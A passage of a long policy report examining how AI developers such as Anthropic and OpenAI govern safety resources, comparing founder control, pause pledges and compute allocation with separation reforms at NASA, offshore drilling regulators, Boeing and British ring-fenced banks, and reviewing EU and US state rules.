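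Anthropic has presented this distance from management as a strength. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nervous investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis. She has a point, since the trust now picks most of the directors, and directors can normally replace a chief executive.

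The trustees' independence is harder to judge. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, was an early trustee. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees may choose sensible directors but be unable to tell whether a safety team has enough chips.

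### The founders' single share

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and similar rights.

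The company now has five classes of shares, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
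| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |

The Class F share's votes adjust to keep the founders at 50.1% of the vote. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and that number would rise if Anthropic issued more Class A shares. The founders therefore win any ordinary vote on which they agree, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

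Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the share, since each has one vote on how to use it. Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

Founder control is a recent addition to Anthropic's prospectus. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the drafts and finds no founder share in the first one. Anthropic added it in a later draft, and in September asked existing shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company justifies the change by saying that the seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

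The arrangement has no fixed end date, but certain events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end it, according to Libnanews. It also starts to expire if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, which would take five departures. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment after a 450-day transition, so the founders' control would last about 18 months beyond the fifth departure. The trust would keep its seats, and the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder but also slow the replacement of directors.

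### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's 2023 terms included a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that a few large investors could form that majority. Investors have less influence under the new structure. Stokel-Walker reports that any change needs substantial agreement among several parties, and thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

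The employees' role looks like a real check, since the founders need somebody else's support. The employees' votes also depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the most influential voters have promised to give away much of their wealth. But a charity also gains from a higher share price, and employees may be loyal to the people who hired them. In 2023 OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. If Anthropic's trustees clashed with Dario Amodei over a profitable product, the founders might find it easy to win the staff over.

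### Moving chips from safety to a launch

Suppose Anthropic is about to launch a model and expects to run short of chips. A manager proposes lending the product team a third of the safety researchers' compute for eight weeks.

Anthropic's executives would almost certainly decide whether to lend chips for eight weeks. The company treats its compute as one pool, and no published rule reserves part of it for safety. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say even over releasing a dangerous model, a much bigger decision than the loan. The board could intervene, but only if someone told it about the loan.

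| Who | When they would probably learn of it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, including several founders | Before the decision | Approve, refuse or reverse it |
| Safety researchers | When the chips disappeared | Object, or tell directors or evaluators |
| The board and its safety and risk committee | If managers reported it or a director asked | Order the chips returned |
| The trustees | If someone told them, or a published safety goal slipped | Advise, or replace directors |
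| METR's evaluators inside the company | If they asked or a researcher told them | Publish a finding |
| Public shareholders | When Anthropic next published its safety share, if at all | Complain or sell |

The trustees could not reverse the loan themselves. They would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones acted. If the trustees heard about the loan in the fourth week and needed six weeks to find and appoint suitable people, the safety researchers would already have had the chips back for two weeks by then, but the experiments that the loan interrupted would still be late.

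New directors might also disagree with one another. If the three other directors backed management, all four of the trust's appointees would have to vote to return the chips. If each had an independent 80% chance of voting that way, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The power to replace directors works better as a threat. A director who expects the trustees to ask about safety resources next year has a reason to ask management about them now, and managers who expect the question may never propose the loan. This only works if the trustees notice small decisions, and a pattern of small loans would be the hardest to notice. The board's safety and risk committee is better placed to watch for such a pattern. The Standard names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Running Novartis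 may leave Narasimhan little time for this work.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. According to the policy, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if their development outpaced the safeguards. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb quotes this passage and recalls the usual comparison with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens. One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

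The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that one company slowing down alone does little good. It tells investors the same, according to thezvi, who reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joins in. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

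This is a serious argument, similar to that of Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer", which hurries because it thinks its competitor would be worse. A promise the company would break under pressure is also of little use, and admitting that is more honest than keeping the old wording.

However, the condition fails when a pause may matter most. If two developers with dangerous models are level, and each has promised to pause only if it has a significant lead, neither pauses, even if each would prefer that both did. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. In the autumn, thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released its next models. Executives could honestly disagree about whether that lead was significant.

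Keeping the old promise had become far more expensive. itbb puts Anthropic's value in September 2023 at about $4 billion. A pause that reduced the company's value by 5% would have cost its owners $200 million then, and would cost $75 billion at the price of the public offering. Outsiders cannot tell how far this influenced the rewrite, but it shows why a promise that is easy to make needs outside enforcement.

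### The roadmap and the Risk Reports

The new policy relies on disclosure. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks it should continue, as in the February report that METR criticised. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It hopes public goals will be a "forcing function" that makes departments cooperate, and that other developers will copy them. Employees, directors and trustees receive a version without redactions.

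The roadmap's goals are projects with deadlines, and they do not commit Anthropic to a number of chips or researchers. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its deadline for broadly strengthening internal security, which would help to stop attackers stealing its models, is 1 July 2027. Its systems could therefore have this capability several months before the stronger security is in place. The 2023 policy might have required a pause because of such a gap, but under the roadmap Anthropic can report that it is on schedule.

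On 5 May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of one of these goals, its "moonshot" security research, from 15 May to 30 September to use the resources for the broader security work. It announced the change and gave a plausible reason, that the broader work would do more for safety, which is the kind of openness the roadmap is supposed to produce. But the resources went from one safety project to another, and outsiders learned of the delay because the project had a public deadline. They would not learn from the roadmap that managers had lent safety researchers' chips to a product launch if no listed goal was delayed.

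### The responsible scaling officer

The Responsible Scaling Policy also puts one executive, the responsible scaling officer, in charge of carrying it out. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Under the version published that month, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the company could deploy it.

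If Kaplan still holds the post, he judges the safety of models that he also helps create. He also has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the amended prospectus lists him as holding about 242 million Class A shares, a figure that may include options. The shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

Kaplan understands the models, and because of his rank, other executives are unlikely to ignore him when he asks for chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly found compute harder to get after Ilya Sutskever, its most influential member, stopped coming to work. A full-time officer with no research duties and no shares would have a much smaller conflict of interest, but might also have much less influence. Anthropic could reduce the conflict and retain some of the influence by keeping Kaplan in the role and requiring a second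 signature from someone who reports to the board's safety committee.

### Whether founder control protects safety

Supporters of founder control worry about shareholders. An investment fund that thought Anthropic was wasting chips on safety could buy a large stake but could not outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. Anthropic has also warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them. Sharing power among seven people is also safer than giving it to one.

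The founders' record offers some support, since Anthropic moved its roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring of 2026, before the founders had any special votes.

The objection is that protection from shareholders does not remove the founders' own interest in the share price. The seven founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offering price, or about $20 billion each. If delaying a model reduced the price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. A summary published with The Straits Times' article says they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $200 million, still a large sum. The charities would bear the rest, as with OpenAI's nonprofit.

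The founders must also answer for commercial results. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chair of the board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Such committees normally consist of independent directors, but Nasdaq allows an exception because the trust controls most of the board seats. So a structure that Anthropic presents as protecting its mission also lets one of its top executives help choose people who will supervise her.

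Suppliers also put pressure on Anthropic, and voting rights give no protection against that pressure. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so Anthropic will have to grow quickly to pay for it.

The company has more freedom in the short term because only about $70 billion of those commitments falls due within 12 months. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. Together, these sums are about three times the amount due, so the company could afford a pause of several months if its founders wanted one.

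The founders' insulation therefore helps against an impatient investor, but not when the founders themselves want to hurry. In that case the trust is the main check inside the company, and it acts slowly. Giving the board's safety committee control over a reserved share of compute would address this more directly than creating another class of shares, because the founders would need the committee's permission to use that compute.

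On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise is broader than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because the promise makes no exception for a close competitor. Adding it to the policy would restore much of what Anthropic removed in February.

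## How other industries separated safety from production

A safety committee that controlled its own chips would be new to AI companies, but other industries have tried similar arrangements. After the loss of a space shuttle, an oil spill, two air crashes and a banking crisis, officials in the United States and Britain tried to stop the people responsible for output from also deciding how much to spend on safety. Auditors and review panels have since checked how well each attempt worked.

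### NASA's independent engineers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Debris had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the debris. According to FlightGlobal reporter Warwick, the board found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety, much as they had before the Challenger accident of 1986. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

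The conflict of interest concerned engineering judgement, particularly the power to waive a technical standard. The shuttle programme held that power and was also responsible for launch dates and costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board.

The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority. According to the recommendation, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomalous event, a judgement similar to the one OpenAI's on-call staff made about the alert of June 2026. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and NASA's page on the accident quotes the board's condition that the authority have no "responsibility for schedule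 or program cost".

NASA first gave the authority to individual experts, called warrant holders, whom its chief engineer appointed for a system such as the orbiter or for an engineering discipline. In 2007 it switched to technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes this design as carrying out the board's recommendation. The technical authorities' funding came from outside the projects they checked, but they also sat on the projects' control boards (NASA, 2013). Slides hosted by the National Academies show that authority over safety and engineering ran through the director of each NASA centre. The slides also contain a simple rule that AI developers could copy: a safety lead whose salary comes from the project can support the process but holds no technical authority.

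This was a compromise, since the board had wanted no connection with cost or schedule. An engineer who attends a project's meetings hears about problems early and is less likely to make impractical demands. Redwood Research makes the same argument for having safety staff inside AI companies. But she also sees the same colleagues every week and knows how much trouble her objections cause them. Separate funding keeps her salary out of the project manager's control, but it does less about the ordinary wish to get along with people.

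The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, and no more crews died. This is weaker evidence for the reforms than it sounds. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, so even if nothing had improved, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68,

or about two in three.

Fifteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA was apparently still working out how much independent technical authority it needed to fund. According to minutes from NASA (2018), the agency began an internal review in 2017 of whether it was still meeting the intent of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, including where the technical authorities' money came from and how much they received. Managers then approved a plan to identify the minimum core of independently funded technical authority and find the gaps in it, according to a decision memo from NASA (2018).

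### Offshore drilling and the regulator that collected the revenue

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and policed their safety. The safety resources at stake were its inspectors and the weight managers gave their findings. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

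A co-chair of the commission that investigated the disaster said that the agency's double role had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also found that the agency's funding had stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew rapidly, as the Arctic research consortium ARCUS reports. Environmental staff told a separate board inside the department that several managers had changed or played down findings to speed up drilling.

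The Interior Department began to split up the Minerals Management Service a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It moved revenue collection to a separate office. In October 2011 it divided the rest of the agency into a leasing bureau and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

The commission thought this did not go far enough because the new divisions still reported to the same undersecretary. It wanted a walled-off safety body whose head would serve a fixed term of five or six years. It also wanted the safety office to pay enough to attract first-rate technical staff, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission* (2011). The old agency's regulators had less expertise than the industry, and moving them into a new bureau would not change that.

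The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the results several times. In 2012 it found that the department had reorganised on schedule but lacked data and could not gauge risks well (Government Executive, 2012). Its next findings, in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), were worse. Nearly six years after the spill, the safety bureau was still using pre-spill procedures to investigate accidents. Some investigators kept their case files on paper, which made it hard for the bureau to review their work. A board was formally responsible for looking for trends in accidents, but officials said it had never produced a report and had stopped operating after the spill. The bureau had also hired a consultant to develop enforcement tools but had not used them.

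None of this appears to result from putting revenue ahead of safety, since the bureau no longer collected revenue. Separation had removed a motive for neglecting safety, but it had not made the bureau good at its job. The bureau told GAO that turning scattered field offices into a national organisation was "a significant cultural shift", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016). GAO later found that the bureau's leaders had set back their own reforms by seeking too little advice from experienced regional staff, Petroleum News reports. In 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government programmes. GAO removed it from the list in 2021, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021), an industry association's summary. The bureau therefore took about ten years to satisfy GAO.

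By then the bureau had undone one of the reforms. In 2011 it had made its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers who oversaw drilling could not overrule them. In February 2015 a deputy director issued a memo putting those staff back under the regional directors. GAO could find no analysis behind the decision, and the division chief did not know the reason for it. Bureau leaders said they wanted the arrangement to match their other national programmes.

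On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior reversed the larger split and merged leasing and safety into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the 2010 disaster resulted mainly from operational failures by companies. It adds that stricter rules on well control and blowout preventers remain in force, and that the two bureaus shared regional offices but had duplicate managers and computer systems.

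The complaint about duplication is fair. The argument about causes is less persuasive, because a company can cause an accident that a better regulator would have prevented. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, the 2011 inquiry found that combining leasing with safety had produced "a confusion of goals". In the same article, the inquiry's lead investigator calls the merger "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, says a well-designed single agency could still focus on safety. The administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, although the interior secretary said he wanted more inspectors.

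Revenue collection remains separate, and the order's stated reason is to avoid conflicts of interest. But the department no longer separates leasing from safety. An official who wants to lease more seabed has a reason to be lenient on safety even if another office collects the payments, much as a research director at an AI company may want a faster launch without handling any revenue.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

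The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every detail of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the checks. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. In this role they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them. The safety resource at stake is their freedom to refuse an approval that Boeing wants.

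Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing then created a board safety committee, moved its engineers under a chief engineer and opened a confidential channel for reporting concerns. In 2021 it separated the office that manages the work the FAA delegates to Boeing from its design engineers and business units, and a year later it gave the employees who do that work an ombudsperson. Congress strengthened the FAA's oversight of those employees in 2020 and ordered a review by outside experts. The experts conducted more than 250 interviews and published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

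The panel found that the new structure had made interference and retaliation harder but not impossible. Managers could still affect the delegated employees' salaries and furlough rankings. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also helped to audit her work for the FAA. Some employees said that managers had treated people differently after they raised concerns about interference, or had given them new assignments they had not requested. The panel relied mainly on interviews and gives no count of such cases, so its findings show that the pressure existed but not how common it was.

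The new reporting lines existed only "on paper" for some engineers, who had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, and Boeing supplied none.

Some of the pressure came through managers at the FAA rather than at Boeing. FAA staff described cases in which these managers had reached an agreement with Boeing and overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA's own specialists without consulting them. Independent checkers need the support of their superiors, even at a government agency.

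Boeing's executives had only a small direct incentive to protect the people who checked safety. Product safety accounted for about 5 of the 116 points in the company's 2022 bonus score, or 4.3%, which is about $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. The full incentive was somewhat larger, because the board had also introduced a rule for taking back executives' pay after serious safety violations. Even so, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that executives would give most of their attention to the goals that determined the rest of their bonus.

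The panel also found that Boeing had detailed procedures for judging decisions about product safety but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions leaves a similar gap.

Boeing and the FAA were also losing experienced staff. Boeing had enough delegated employees, but experienced ones had left or retired during the pandemic, and those who remained had less time to train their successors. Even a fully independent checker may miss a fault they have never seen before.

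The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, according to FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the head of the FAA cut that to 90 days, according to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Safety staff at an AI company have no outside body that can shorten a deadline on their behalf.

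### Britain's ring-fenced banks

The closest precedent for reserving compute is "ring-fencing", a term from British bank regulation. The resource it reserves is the money that people and small businesses deposit. A banking group with an investment bank would like to use that money for trading and corporate finance, because deposits are cheap. Research cited in HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) found that between 2010 and 2019 deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than borrowing on wholesale markets. If a group could move £10 billion of deposits to its investment bank, it would save roughly £70 million a year. But if the investment bank then collapsed, the bank that took the deposits could fail too.

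In 2011, after the financial crisis, the UK's Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the economist John Vickers, proposed separating retail banking from investment banking. Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019. A group with more than £25 billion of retail deposits had to put its core retail banking into a separate legal company, called a ring-fenced bank. That company must be able to keep serving its customers if the rest of the group fails. It cannot do most investment banking, and it must deal with its sister companies on the same terms as it would with unrelated companies. If it lends to them, it has to hold capital against the risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, writes and enforces the detailed rules. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander all have ring-fenced banks.

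HM Treasury's review describes several costs of ring-fencing but gives no total. A growing business that needs a product its ring-fenced bank cannot sell has to move to another bank or another part of the group, where loans may cost more. Banking groups have had to run some services separately inside and outside the ring-fence. Some banks also showed the Treasury that their ring-fenced companies held more cash than they needed, which they would have liked to use elsewhere. A manager with idle chips in a safety reserve would make the same argument, but in both cases the separation is partly meant to preserve a surplus.

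An independent panel led by Keith Skeoch reported in 2022 that ring-fencing had made the large retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. It recommended keeping ring-fencing but said the rules were too rigid because so much of the detail was in legislation. It also wanted the government to align them with newer rules for dealing with failing banks. None of the five groups has failed since 2019, so, as with the shuttle, ring-fencing has not been tested by the event it was designed for.

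The government has since loosened the rules. In February 2025 it raised the threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion of deposits and exempted retail-focused banks that do little trading. In May 2026 it proposed to let each ring-fenced bank use an allowance of up to 10% of its risk-weighted credit assets for activities currently forbidden to it. The Treasury estimates this could release up to £80 billion of finance. HM Treasury (2026) consulted on the details until 8 September. On the day that consultation opened, the regulator proposed to abolish its restrictions on sharing services across the fence, according to PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026).

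Some banks also wanted to lend depositors' money across the ring-fence without holding capital against the risk. The government refused because this would make the two sides financially dependent on each other. The banks themselves disagreed about the idea, and some feared it would weaken depositors' confidence. So ministers relaxed the rules on products, staff and systems but kept the rule that separates the money. An AI developer could similarly let its safety and product teams share engineers and software freely, but prevent the product team from taking the safety team's chips.

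### How long the separations lasted

The board that investigated the Columbia accident had "no confidence", as quoted by Warwick, that NASA could run the shuttle safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. It therefore asked NASA to report to Congress every year on the independent authority and its other organisational reforms. What happened in all four cases suggests that the board's concern was justified.

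| Separation | What created it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's engineering authority from cost and schedule | NASA policy, after the 2003 inquiry | NASA adopted a less separate design in 2007 |
| Offshore environmental staff from regional managers | An internal reorganisation in 2011 | A deputy director's memo ended it in 2015 |
| Offshore safety from leasing | An order by the interior secretary, carried out by October 2011 | Another secretary's order ended it in July 2026 |
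| Offshore revenue from leasing and safety | The same 2010 order | Still in place |
| Boeing's delegated staff from its design and business units | A company restructuring in 2021 | Incomplete in early 2024 |
| UK retail banking from investment banking | An Act of Parliament in 2013, fully in force from 2019 | Looser since 2025, but deposits are still protected |

On the whole, the separations were about as hard to undo as they had been to create. A memo was enough to move the environmental staff back, and a signature was enough to merge the two offshore bureaus. The British government has needed independent panels, public consultations and votes in Parliament to change a law, and the banks have had to argue publicly for each relaxation. The pattern is suggestive, but there are only a few cases, and the British ring-fence is still young. The offshore revenue office is an exception, since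 a secretary could presumably abolish it as easily as the others.

The British government plans to move much of the detail of ring-fencing from legislation into the regulator's own rules. This makes sense because even small technical updates now take up ministers' and Parliament's time. But the regulator will then be able to loosen or tighten those details with much less outside attention.

Among AI developers, Anthropic's pledge to pause resembled the environmental division because the company had the power to rewrite the policy itself and used it. OpenAI's safety committee is better protected because of the company's agreement with California.

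Loosening a rule can be reasonable. By 2026 Britain had tools for handling a failing bank that did not exist when Vickers reported, and NASA's engineers may well catch more problems from inside project meetings than from headquarters. Loosening a rule is troubling when nobody records a reason. GAO asked the safety bureau to analyse the risks of having changed its 2011 reporting lines and to document the result, but did not tell it to restore them. Any AI company could do a similar analysis and document it before moving people or chips out of safety work.

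### Where AI developers differ

The people in these cases had legal authority. An offshore inspector who finds a dangerous violation can have the equipment shut down. The British regulator can make rules that a bank must follow, and a Boeing engineer who refuses to approve a part is using authority delegated by the FAA. A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who objects to a launch has no such authority and is disagreeing with her managers as an employee. If legal authority did not fully protect Boeing's delegated staff from pressure, a similar reorganisation inside an AI company would probably protect its safety staff less.

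The older industries also know their hazards better. American inspectors visit offshore structures roughly 12,000 times a year, about nine visits per structure, and check them against written rules based on past accidents. NASA's board could ask for an authority to control technical standards because the shuttle already had them, whereas AI developers are still writing theirs. An independent AI safety authority would therefore have to rely on judgement more often than on rules. Its independence would be more valuable as a result, because managers can influence a judgement more easily than a measurement, but its mistakes would also be harder to detect.

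These industries also fund safety work differently. NASA headquarters could fund independent engineers from a budget that Congress provided, whereas an AI company's safety budget comes from its customers and investors. A ring-fenced bank supports itself by lending out its deposits at interest. Chips that an AI company reserves for safety earn nothing, so its managers would have a reason to reconsider the allocation every quarter.

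Banks also had far more time. More than seven years passed between Vickers's proposal and the day the British fence took full effect, and the American safety bureau needed about a decade to satisfy its auditors. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated software engineering are even roughly right, a separation that took as long as either would come too late for the period its forecasters worry about most. A company could still make some of the changes in weeks. For instance, it could stop managers who are responsible for launch dates from setting its risk evaluators' pay and appraisals. Boeing had not fully done this five years after the second crash.

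## Legal duties on safety resources, audits and disclosure

No government yet restricts what an AI developer can do with the chips its safety researchers use, in the way that British law restricts what a banking group can do with its retail deposits. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had adopted safety rules for the largest developers, and six technology companies had signed an accord at the White House. None of these sets a minimum safety budget or share of compute, and none appears to require a company to publish what its safety teams receive. The European rules come closest, because they include compute among the resources that people managing AI risks must have.

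### Europe's "appropriate" resources

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies may instead show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, according to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards. Meta must still comply with the Act, and signing the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies.

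The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Under that chapter, a company's management must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone responsible for managing systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists these resources as staff, money, information and compute. The allocation must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A regulator could use this wording against a company that gave its safety team almost nothing. The wording would be much harder to use against a company that gave the team 4% of its compute when the team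 had asked for 8%, because each side could find an expert to call its own figure appropriate.

There is a reasonable case for not setting a fixed share. The Code ties a company's effort to the risks of its models, and a share that suits the developer of the most dangerous model would be wasteful for the developer of a model that barely meets the threshold. But without a set share or a method for calculating one, a company with a financial interest in the answer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate.

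A company is also presumed to comply with the Code's provisions on risk oversight if it follows a set structure. In that structure, the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and is not responsible for research or products. A board committee or similar body oversees the process.

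Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI, could not fill the monitoring role under this structure. Nor could Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, if he is still both chief science officer and responsible scaling officer. Either company could give the role to someone else. It could also argue that its existing structure works, because the Code offers this structure as only one way to comply.

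### Time and access under the Code

The Code is more specific about testing. Evaluation teams must have enough compute to repeat tests and run several at once, and enough engineering help to fix faults that make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they also get the model's reasoning traces, data from inside the model and a version with the fewest safeguards.

Teams must also have adequate time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. The 20 days are only an example, however, so a company can argue that a particular test needs less time.

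Outside evaluators must also test a model, with adequate access, information, time and resources. The Code lets a company skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. A company can also skip outside testing if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This second exception could matter a lot, because few people are qualified to do this work.

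After a release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model for continued monitoring. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These rules give evaluators more freedom than the embedded evaluators had in OpenAI's 2026 pilots, but they apply after the model is on the market, when it is too late to delay the launch.

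A company must carry out its full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. During development, lighter tests at suitable points are enough unless something changes the earlier assessment. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model might have needed only the lighter tests.

The Code requires companies to disclose information about some safety resources to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Each report on a new model must describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received. The AI Office could notice if one developer gave its testers a tenth of the compute that another did. The requirement does not cover safety research in general, and the public sees at most a summary from which the company has removed sensitive commercial information.

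Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. A recall would hurt a developer far more than most fines, but the Commission would probably hesitate to impose such a drastic penalty over a dispute about how many chips were appropriate.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in 2026, and its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's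 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must cover internal governance, but the Act does not define good governance, so a company could describe a structure in which the head of products sets the safety budget.

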